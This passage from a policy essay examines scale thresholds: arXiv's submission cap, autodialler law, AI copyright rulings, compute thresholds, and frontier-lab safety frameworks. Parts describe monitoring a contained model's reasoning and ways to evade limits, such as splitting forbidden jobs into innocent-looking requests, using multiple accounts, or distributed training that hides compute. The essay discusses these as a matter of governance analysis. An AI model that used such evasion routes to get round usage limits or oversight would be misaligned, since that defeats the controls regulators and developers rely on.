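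Rejected papers also count towards the cap, as Avasthi (2026) notes. This makes sense if the purpose is to save moderators' time, since a bad paper takes at least as long to check as a good one. Avasthi objects to that purpose because it means human capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month, although researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. But removing the cap wouldn't give arXiv more moderators. It would replace a known limit with a queue in which the most prolific submitters have the most papers waiting.

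The cap did not stop submissions from rising. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4.4 percent more than in September. Because October is a day longer, submissions per day rose only about 1 percent.

The cap may still have prevented several thousand papers. Submissions also jumped between September and October in 2024, from 20,569 to roughly 24,000, and the same percentage rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000. But one earlier year is too little to establish a pattern, and arXiv had changed other rules too. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, Gault writes, and by July, according to the CERN Courier (2026), authors risked a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. A single monthly total isn't enough to separate the effects of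 these rules.

The total is also the wrong measure of the cap, because it can rise even when the heaviest submitters send far fewer papers. Suppose that 500 people sent eight papers each in September, or 4,000 altogether, and that the cap cut this to 1,000 in October. If everyone else sent 4,789 more papers than the month before, the total would rise by exactly as much as it did. To judge the cap, one would need to know how many papers came from people who used to send more than two, and how long moderators now take.

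Those figures may show whether large collaborations are having different co-authors submit their papers, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects. Only the person who submits a paper uses up an allowance, so a team of 20 can post 40 papers a month, but someone working alone can post only two. Restricting solitary authors most may suit arXiv if most of the surge in submissions comes from individuals with chatbots, but it also limits lone researchers whom AI has made more productive.

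### What a dialling machine could do

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 regulates the equipment used to make calls rather than the number of calls. Callers generally need a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system". The Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* quotes the definition, which covers "equipment which has the capacity" to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. A company that uses such equipment to send one text without consent violates the Act just as one that sends a million does, but it owes far less because each recipient can sue for $500 per text.

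The word "capacity" left it unclear whether the law covers only what equipment does or also what it could do. In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that it also covers what a device could do with new software. The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading in 2018 because it would have made every smartphone an autodialler, since anyone can download an app that dials automatically.

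The U.S. Supreme Court considered the definition of an autodialler in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about logins to an account he had never opened. He argued that Facebook had used an autodialler, since its system stored his number and texted it automatically. The Ninth Circuit agreed with him. Facebook replied that its system had no random or sequential number generator.

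All nine justices ruled for Facebook, mostly on grammatical grounds. Duguid argued that the words about a number generator applied only to equipment that produces numbers, but the Court held that they also apply to equipment that stores them. The decision did not settle whether equipment's unused abilities count. But the justices worried about how far a capacity rule would reach, and Courthouse News quotes Justice Sotomayor's warning that Duguid's reading "would capture virtually all modern cell phones".

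The narrower reading fits the harm Congress had in mind. A machine that dials at random will sometimes ring an emergency line, and one that dials in sequence can block all of a hospital's hundred consecutive numbers. A caller who has chosen whom to ring doesn't need a number generator, so using one suggests that he doesn't care whom he reaches. The EU similarly uses the word "untargeted" to identify face scraping by people who don't care whose faces they collect.

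By 2021, the use of an autodialler was already a poor sign of bulk calling. In *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, Shanor called the technology obsolescent because marketers had moved on to stored lists. Duguid had made a similar point, and the Court answered that it could not rewrite the statute to update it. A company can now text a list of a million mobile numbers without using an autodialler in the legal sense, although other rules, such as those on do-not-call lists, may still restrict it.

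AI weakens this kind of rule further. An AI agent can look up each person, find their number and write a message that suits them, so a caller can reach a million people without dialling anyone at random. A rule against indiscriminate activity limits scale only while choosing the targets takes a lot of work. The European ban could weaken in the same way if software became good enough at giving a reason for each face it collects.

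A different provision of the 1991 law has lasted better because it concerns what the recipient hears, so a caller can't avoid it by dialing differently. It restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in 2024 the FCC declared that AI-generated voices are artificial. Trial judges don't have to accept that reading, but it is easy to apply.

### A flood of competing books

Under the American doctrine of fair use, a judge decides whether someone may copy a work without permission by considering four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the person copied, and the effect on its market. Copyright law sets no numerical limit on copying and has no list of restricted equipment. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court applied the four factors to AI training and disagreed about whether scale matters.

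Judge William Alsup ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Authors had complained that Claude would produce works that competed with theirs. Alsup compared this to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to "an explosion of competing works". He held that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition, and that training Claude on their books was fair use.

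Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate websites. His argument, known as market dilution, runs as follows:

1. The effect on the market is the most important factor, because copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create.
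2. Training on books helps to create a product with which one person can write countless competing works, in a tiny fraction of the usual time.
3. Those works can take sales from the originals even if they contain none of the same sentences.
4. So the copying can undermine the incentive to write, and it may then be unlawful however original the product is.

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed because Alsup focused on the fact that pupils and models both learn from books, while Chhabria focused on how much time and effort each competing book takes to produce once the learning is over. Suppose a writing school has 30 graduates who each finish a novel every two years, which makes 15 novels a year. If a person with a language model can produce a novel in an hour (an invented figure), he needs about two working days to produce 15.

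The judge thought Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably sell as before, but that less famous biographies of Johnson would not, and that typical romance and spy novels were also at risk. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* quotes his fear that AI books could keep "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". This harm is hard to prove because the writers with the most to lose may not have published anything yet.

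Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had hardly mentioned dilution and had no evidence of it. They relied instead on arguments he called clear losers, including that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books. Meta had produced data showing no effect on their sales, according to the Mass Law Blog. According to the same blog, future plaintiffs would have to show that the particular model can and will produce full-length works in the same genre, that these works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' books.

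Chhabria decided the case on the lack of evidence, so ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) treats his view that most such training is illegal as dicta, remarks that weren't necessary to the result. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) prefers Alsup's analysis, which it calls thoughtful and well-reasoned.

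Alsup's own objection to dilution is that authors have never had a right to be free of rivals. A new spy novel may ruin the sales of an old one, and the law encourages that competition. Chhabria can answer that the fourth factor concerns the copying's effect on the market, and that Congress did not limit it to sales lost to copies. But he also quotes the Supreme Court's view that copyright serves the "broad public availability" of literature. If readers get more spy novels they like at lower prices, it isn't obvious that the flood defeats this purpose, unless it eventually leaves readers without something that only human authors would have written.

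It is harder to connect the copying to the harm. If Meta had left out any one of the thirteen authors' books, Llama would write spy novels just as well. The flood of competing books comes from copying the whole collection, so each author can prove that he lost sales but not that he lost them because Meta copied his book. A judge could reply that one company did all the copying and should answer for all of it, like the torturer who turns the dial through every setting himself. That would establish who is responsible, but it wouldn't explain why a novelist whose book Meta missed has no claim when he loses just as many sales.

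The test also depends on how people use the model, which no one knows until years after the developer copies the books. If users mostly write computer code with it, the market for novels survives and the copying was probably fair, but the same copying may turn out to have been illegal if they publish a million romances. Restricting the sale of machine-written novels would address the harm more directly, but it would limit what people may publish and be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

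Chhabria's remedy would usually be payment, because a company that loses on fair use can buy a licence and carry on. Here scale helps the companies' argument. McKenna and Hartzog point out that whether a licensing market is feasible depends on how many licences a model needs. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to pirated books, but it found that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organisation licensed them collectively. If clearing each book took an hour of a lawyer's time at $200, the legal fees for 500,000 books would use up the $100 million before any author was paid. But Chhabria thought the companies would find a way to pay, because they expect billions or even trillions of dollars from these products.

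Alsup had held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 a book. Scale was not what made the piracy unlawful, since pirating a single book would have been just as unlawful. The settlement didn't resolve the disagreement about training. Both rulings came from trial judges, so neither binds the judges in the dozens of other AI copyright cases that McKenna and Hartzog counted as pending in 2026.

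### Certainty, fit and splitting

Suppose someone has an AI agent write and send 50,000 individual sales texts in a day. Under a limit of 100 a day, she would know that the 101st text broke the rule. But she could send 100 from each of 500 accounts, and the limit would then work only if somebody could link the accounts.

The autodialler law doesn't depend on how many accounts she uses, so she gains nothing by splitting the work between several. It doesn't cover her anyway, because the agent takes the numbers from a list. Rules about equipment give people a reason to redesign the equipment to avoid them, and when lawmakers try to prevent this with a broader definition, the definition ends up covering everybody's phone.

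A judge applying a standard, as in copyright, could ignore how many accounts were used and consider how 50,000 texts affected the people who received them, so splitting the texts among accounts would be nearly useless. But the sender would learn whether she had broken the law only after a lawsuit, and the recipients would need evidence of harm that few of them could afford to collect.

Numerical limits work best where a single body handles all the acts. arXiv receives every submission itself, and an exchange records every order, so both can count without an investigation. No single body handles all email. Whoever enforces a limit must also be able to tell users apart, which is why arXiv's endorsement rule matters to its cap. Without that rule, anyone could submit another two papers a month by registering a new account.

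A crude number also matters less when the consequence of crossing it is mild. If a threshold of two messages a second is slightly too low, some trading firms have to get a licence they don't need. If arXiv's cap is too low, good papers appear a month late. Prison for the 101st email would be indefensible if the sender had done nothing else wrong, and Congress sensibly required dishonesty as well. A legislature that wants to restrict an honest act by number alone should probably make the consequence of exceeding the limit mild, such as a delay, a fee or a duty to register.

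All three designs can go out of date, but some are easier to update. Judges can adapt fair use because the Supreme Court has told them to take account of "significant changes in technology". In *Duguid*, however, the Court said it could not update a definition that Congress had fixed in 1991. arXiv calls its cap a stopgap and can change it quickly. The European Commission set the threshold of two messages a second in a delegated regulation, which it can amend without a new directive from the EU's legislature. That flexibility is worth copying wherever technology changes faster than legislation, as with the compute thresholds for AI models.

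## What do the thresholds for advanced AI models measure?

Legislators mostly base thresholds for the most advanced AI models on the amount of computation used to train a model or on its developer's revenue. AI companies base their own thresholds on what a model can do, including how much it speeds up work on the next one. Hardly any threshold for these models counts what people do with them, whereas the spam statute counts emails and arXiv counts papers.

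### Arithmetic, money and users

| Rule | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California and New York, "frontier" models | Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| California and New York, large developers | Annual revenue | Over $500 million |
| EU presumption of wide reach | Registered business users in the EU | At least 10,000 |

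The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a model qualifies if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives regulators a definite cutoff.

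California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. Any developer above it has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, though the bill the legislature first passed counted spending on compute instead of revenue. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is partly a plan for complying with California's law.

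Training compute measures how much computation went into making a model, not how much people do with it. A model below the threshold can answer a billion requests a day. Legislators count compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, though developers now also add ability in other ways. Revenue is even less related to danger, and California's revenue test mainly exempts firms that would struggle with the paperwork. A start-up that had spent $2 billion of investors' money on training but sold nothing would escape the state's fuller duties, although its model might be as dangerous as Google's.

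Only the last row of the table is based on the number of users. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model, including the number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market once 10,000 registered business users have access. Counting users makes sense if the worry is that one model's mistakes will recur everywhere, as in Creel and Hellman's example of employers who all buy the same screening software. But 10,000 bakeries that use a model to write menus would meet the threshold, while a firm that builds the model into software for every hospital in Europe would count as one user.

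### More of an old danger, or a new one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical ones could create a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm that nobody has seen before. This distinction resembles McKenna and Hartzog's between "more" and "different". OpenAI treats "different" more strictly by requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whereas a High model needs them only before release.

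The High threshold for cyberattacks measures scale in the ordinary sense. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, even if the attacks are all of familiar kinds. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches this threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

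In practice the two levels overlap. OpenAI worries about High cyber capabilities because many more attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, an effect that appears only at scale. In biology, a model can reach Critical by carrying out every step of producing an agent that governments already regulate, with no person involved. That part of the definition is about unit cost, because the weapon already exists and the model only removes the human labour needed to make it.

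OpenAI also considers scale when it chooses which dangers to track. The danger must be "net new", meaning that without frontier AI people could not bring about the same outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A familiar crime could therefore count as net new if AI made it cheap enough. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which rules out most harms that build up slowly. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because its risks didn't fit these criteria, and now deals with it through usage rules and monitoring.

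OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If fraudsters used a model to steal $1,000 from each of a million people, they would take $1 billion in total. The grouping problem arises again here, because that loss counts only if the million thefts are a single incident.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes what Google calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google recommends only moderately strict security for such a model, partly because of the "lower velocity" of the harm. If manipulation takes months to work, people have time to notice and respond.

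For weapons and cyberattacks, Google's thresholds depend on whether a model's help leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because the thresholds are based on expected harm, a model could in principle reach them by giving a little help to a great many people.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known types of these weapons. It reaches the second if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new types, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The second threshold resembles the argument from a lapsed assumption. The danger was rare because few people had the skill, and the skill is no longer scarce once a model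 can substitute for it.

### Thresholds for speed

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and these measure speed directly.

| Company | Pace that crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic | Twice the rate of progress | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
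| Google | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |

Faster progress can be dangerous even if each new model is no more dangerous than it would have been at a slower pace. OpenAI gives the example of progress that takes four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which implies that it took about 20 weeks then. Suppose safety testers need six weeks per model. At the old pace, they would finish 14 weeks before the next model arrived, but at the new pace, it would arrive two weeks before they finished.

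The gap between Anthropic's multiple and OpenAI's is larger than it looks because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is like having nine times as much compute. A year at Anthropic's multiple of two would be like having 9², or 81 times as much, while a year at OpenAI's multiple of five would be like having 9⁵, or 59,049 times as much.

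*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the fivefold threshold too permissive and objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" or "several months". It proposes that OpenAI should halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Outsiders could check this limit more easily than OpenAI's threshold. But it measures the length of tasks a model can finish, not the speed of research, and a company might speed up its research fivefold with models that can do only short tasks but do them very cheaply.

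Anthropic and Google each have a second test, which includes unit cost. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A model reaches Google's highest level if it can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at about the same cost. A model that could replace the staff at 100 times the cost would not meet either test. If its price fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for fixed test scores, it would come within Anthropic's factor of five in about 14 months.

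In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the research threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

Whether that is close to doubling depends on what AI is speeding up. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, which Anthropic distinguishes from researchers' productivity. Suppose AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, while computing power keeps tripling each year. If algorithms improve twice as fast, a year brings 3 × 3², or 27 times as much effective compute, which equals a year and a half of normal progress. If they improve three times as fast, a year brings 3 × 3³, or 81 times as much, which equals two years of normal progress and is exactly Anthropic's threshold. On this reading, Anthropic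 is well short of the threshold by METR's main estimate and at the threshold by its highest. If the 1.9 refers to overall progress, Anthropic is nearly there. The finding that Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold is defensible, but the margin is thin for a threshold meant to give warning.

In February, Anthropic had concluded that another model did not reach an earlier version of this threshold. It wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

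### How a company decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. If a model gets that score, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, such as a trial with outside experts or a laboratory study. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

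A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could use it in the world. OpenAI therefore sometimes acts because it can't rule a capability out. It did this on 7 August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and had automated monitors read its written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour.

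OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, it paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. That is consistent with the framework if those requirements were adequate, but OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself. It did say it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

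The evidence on weapons is harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version reported that the model had reached the first weapons threshold but not the second, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work with the model on a research problem about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

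If a working day is eight hours, the teams did 15 days' work in two days. But the plans probably wouldn't have worked, since no report in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic's second threshold is about replacing rare experts, and the number of days saved can't show whether a model can do that. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't reached this threshold, but wants to know what result would have shown that it had. That is a fair request, because unless Anthropic specifies this in advance, it can explain away any result after seeing it.

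### Compared with what?

Companies rarely ask how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. They ask how much it adds to what people could do anyway, which they call its marginal risk. The argument for this approach has three steps:

1. A model causes harm only to the extent that people do more damage with it than they would have done without it.
2. Search engines, textbooks, experts and rival models already provide much of what it offers.
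3. Where it adds little, a restriction prevents little harm and still costs honest users something.

OpenAI puts a model in its lowest tier for weapons if the model offers minimal advantage over search engines or public information. A model reaches the next tier if it gives a novice meaningful help, similar to talking directly to a specialist. This is sensible because refusing to repeat information that is already easy to find doesn't make anyone safer.

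Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, moderate improvements count cumulatively, whereas a series of them could escape Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule.

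However, Google and OpenAI also allow comparisons with rivals' current models. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a model that has High or Critical capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

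Suppose five companies each offer an equally capable model without safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the other four would still be available. These companies are in much the same position as Parfit's torturers, and all five will pass a test that is applied to one company at a time. Anthropic has responded to this problem by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones.

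Another error in the argument is to assess the risk one user at a time. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of committing a certain fraud successfully by one in 1,000. In a trial with 200 people, researchers would expect 0.2 extra successes and would probably see none. If a million people tried the fraud with the model's help, there would be about 1,000 extra successes. To estimate the total added loss, a company would have to multiply the added chance by the number of people likely to try and by the loss from each success. A small trial provides little information about the added chance and none about how many people are likely to try.

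The model may even add nothing to each act. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written phishing emails did about as well as an expert's, so the uplift per email was roughly zero. But an expert who spends half an hour on each email can write 16 in a working day, while a program can write a million. Comparing the model with an expert also ignores that experts charge for their time and may refuse to help a criminal. Similarly, comparing it with a search engine ignores that hardly anyone would spend 15 days finding the information, though it may all be public.

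Benefits also multiply with the number of users, so a model with small effects and many users doesn't necessarily need restricting. But companies should estimate marginal risk for the number of users they expect, and they already do some of this. When Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider the size of the release, because a small private release may be much less dangerous than a large public one. OpenAI's weapons threshold for novices also depends partly on numbers. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people had the skill to do something dangerous and ten million had a basic technical background, a model that gave the larger group that skill would increase the number of capable people a thousandfold, even if it taught the original 10,000 nothing.

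### One model with two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released on 9 November 2026, as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

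When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older and less capable model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 in most of its applications, and biology questions go to Opus 5. This applies the idea of marginal risk to each request separately, because the user gets only what an existing model could already provide. Mistaken flags also do less harm, because someone whose harmless question sets off the safeguards still gets an answer. Anthropic first split a model this way in June, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5 percent of sessions triggered the safeguards. On one test of scientific work in November, Fable scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3 percent, so the safeguards seem to reduce performance on ordinary science only slightly.

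The split limits who may use a capability but not how much they use it. A security company that Anthropic has approved could run Mythos on a million programs, while an unapproved user can't get its full strength for even one flagged request. Mythos and Fable cost the same per token, so price doesn't limit how much either is used. Anthropic says Fable can coordinate more than a thousand "subagents", or helper agents, on one job.

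A limit on access doesn't require counting use, so nobody has to decide whether two accounts belong together or when the count restarts. But the vetting has to be right, because a dishonest applicant who is approved, or a thief with an approved customer's password, can use the capability without limit. Someone without approval can also try to divide a forbidden job into requests that each look innocent. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which should help it connect such requests.

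Access limits don't help much when the problem is honest use in bulk. Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1, the September version, search source code for flaws. One flaw report helps the people who maintain a program, but 10,000 accurate reports in a week could overwhelm a small team of volunteers, and the flaws would stay open while they worked through the backlog. Checking who sent the reports wouldn't help them. They would need a limit on volume, more like arXiv's cap on papers.

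## Can a scale threshold for AI be administered?

Limits on the amount of AI activity raise many of the questions that American judges have struggled with since *Jones*, but only some of what those judges learned applies to AI. The Fourth Amendment restrains the state, while the thresholds for advanced models bind companies. Judges mostly apply the amendment after the police have acted, when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence. A developer has to know its duties before it spends heavily on training a model, and excluding evidence is no remedy once millions of people use that model.

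Search law also protects people individually. Antoine Jones could complain that police had tracked his car for 28 days, but if a model slightly raises everyone's risk of a power cut caused by a cyberattack, nobody has a comparable complaint until one happens. McKenna and Hartzog expect private lawsuits, which mostly compensate individuals, to do little about harms that emerge only past some threshold. A regulator therefore has to consider the total risk, often before anyone can prove harm.

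The questions about which acts to group together and over what period to count them also apply to AI, but the answers carry over less well. Kerr warned that courts would take so many years to settle these questions that the technologies would be obsolete by then, and AI changes faster than GPS did. Developers have one advantage over the police, because they plan the size of a training run before starting it, while an officer can't tell how many photographs a license plate query will return.

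### Six tests

Adapted to AI, Kerr's questions give six tests of a threshold:

1. What does it count?
2. Whose acts does it group together?
3. Over what period?
4. Who can see the count?
5. What happens to someone who crosses it?
6. Who can revise it, and how quickly?

| Test | Training compute | Volume of use | Evaluated capability | Category rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Clear: operations | Fairly clear: tokens or messages | Disputed: success on tests | None needed |
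| Grouping | Mostly clear: one model | Hard: accounts, people or firms | Fairly clear: one model and its tools | None needed |
| Period | Mostly clear: all of training | A choice: day, month or year | Until the model or its tools change | None needed |
| Who sees it | Developer, often a cloud company | Provider, unless users run the model themselves | Developer and invited testers | Anyone who sees one act |
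| Consequence | Mild: reports and plans | Mild: a delay or identity check | Heavy: safeguards or a halt | Varies, but applies from the first act |
| Revision | Often slow | Fast | Fast, but by the developer | Slow |

Training compute does best on the first four tests. Engineers know roughly how many operations a run will take, and the run produces one model for one developer. The period is the whole of training, though lawyers can dispute whether that includes later adjustments or the training of an older model that the developer reused. Outsiders can partly check the figure because many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to require those companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records, as banks must. Crossing the threshold usually means paperwork, so a slightly wrong number does little damage. The European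 Commission must keep the EU's criteria up to date, as Caputo notes, but a number in a statute normally stays there until legislators amend it.

Volume of use is easy to count because companies charge for it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all measure tokens request by request, according to Ansari. A limit on requests would work less well, because one request can now start a thousand helper agents and would count the same as a simple question. Overlapping limits for a day, a month and a year, as in American spam law, would stop most attempts to evade a limit through timing. The main weakness is in deciding whose use to count together, since one person may have many accounts and one account may serve a company with 50,000 staff. Nobody counts use when people run a model on their own computers. On the other hand, a provider can change a usage limit in an afternoon, and a customer who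 reaches it usually just has to wait.

Evaluated capability is closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to measure. A score applies to a model with particular tools and a particular number of attempts, and it can go out of date when someone builds better tools. Developers run most of the tests themselves and decide which outsiders may take part. A result can halt development, so an error in either direction is serious. Companies can revise their tests with every model, which keeps the tests current but also lets a company change a threshold it is about to cross.

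A rule that covers a whole category of acts, as *Chatrie* did for phone location records, avoids the need to count them. But a law requiring approval for any use of AI to look for software flaws would cover a student checking her homework as well as someone scanning every hospital in the country. Category rules suit acts that are rarely innocent even on a small scale. Lawmakers also have to define new categories as people find new uses for AI, which they tend to do slowly.

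### When a fixed number is worth having

Lawyers call a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations a rule, and a requirement such as taking reasonable care a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or regulator decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules take more work to create, but standards take more work each time someone applies them. Rules therefore make most sense where the same situation comes up often.

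Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule for AI models costs $10 million in research and hearings to design and $10,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply to each model, because experts have to study every one. The rule becomes cheaper overall at the nineteenth model. A provider with a million heavy users clearly needs a rule for them. The decision is closer for a regulator who deals with five leading developers, particularly if the rule goes out of date after two years. The rule would then save money only if each developer released about two models a year.

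Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. That favours a rule for training runs, which developers can't undo. But he distinguishes when a law's content is set from how simple the law is. A published list of fifty tests with pass marks would be a complicated rule, while "does this model significantly help people make weapons?" is a simple standard. So developers who want certainty about capability don't have to rely on counting operations. A company could publish in advance which results would show that its model had crossed a threshold, as Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to do.

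### Many accounts, many small models

Suppose a provider lets each account send 1,000 requests a day, and a false identity that can open an account costs $5. Someone who wants to send a million requests in a day needs 1,000 accounts, which adds $5,000, or half a cent a request. If the accounts survive for 30 days, the extra cost falls to about a sixtieth of a cent a request. A stricter identity check that raised the price of a false identity to $500 would increase that to 1.7 cents. A limit on each account therefore does little without a check on who opens accounts. Ansari considered how current identity checks would hold up against users, developers and others with varying skill and resources, and rated the checks adequate in only two of the six situations where they applied.

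A customer can also divide the work between companies, each of which sees only its own share. Regulators could stop this by linking everyone's accounts, but they would need a record of who uses which AI system and how much. To catch a forbidden job split into innocent-looking requests, they would also need the requests themselves. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Investigators could search the records retrospectively, as they did with Google's Location History. Regulators need only the totals to enforce a limit on volume, so they should not collect anything else.

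Developers can also split their work across several models. If a company trained ten specialised models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each, it would use 2 × 10²⁶ in total, but no single model would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. A small program could then send each customer's question to the right model. All ten models would exceed the EU's lower threshold. California could group models that a company sells as one product, but deciding what counts as one product would take its lawyers considerable time.

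Spreading the training of one model over many sites doesn't change the legal count of operations, because they still belong to the same model, but it can hide them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could train a very large model this way in two years. In its scenario, each site has the equivalent of at most 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and the sites communicate over ordinary home internet connections. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site could do about 4 × 10²³ in two years. The developer would need about 25 sites to pass the EU's threshold and 250 to pass California's, before allowing for time lost to the slow connections.

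According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold are harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would intrude on many more owners. They could also ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic between sites, though skilled evaders might disguise it.

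### Ability that training compute misses

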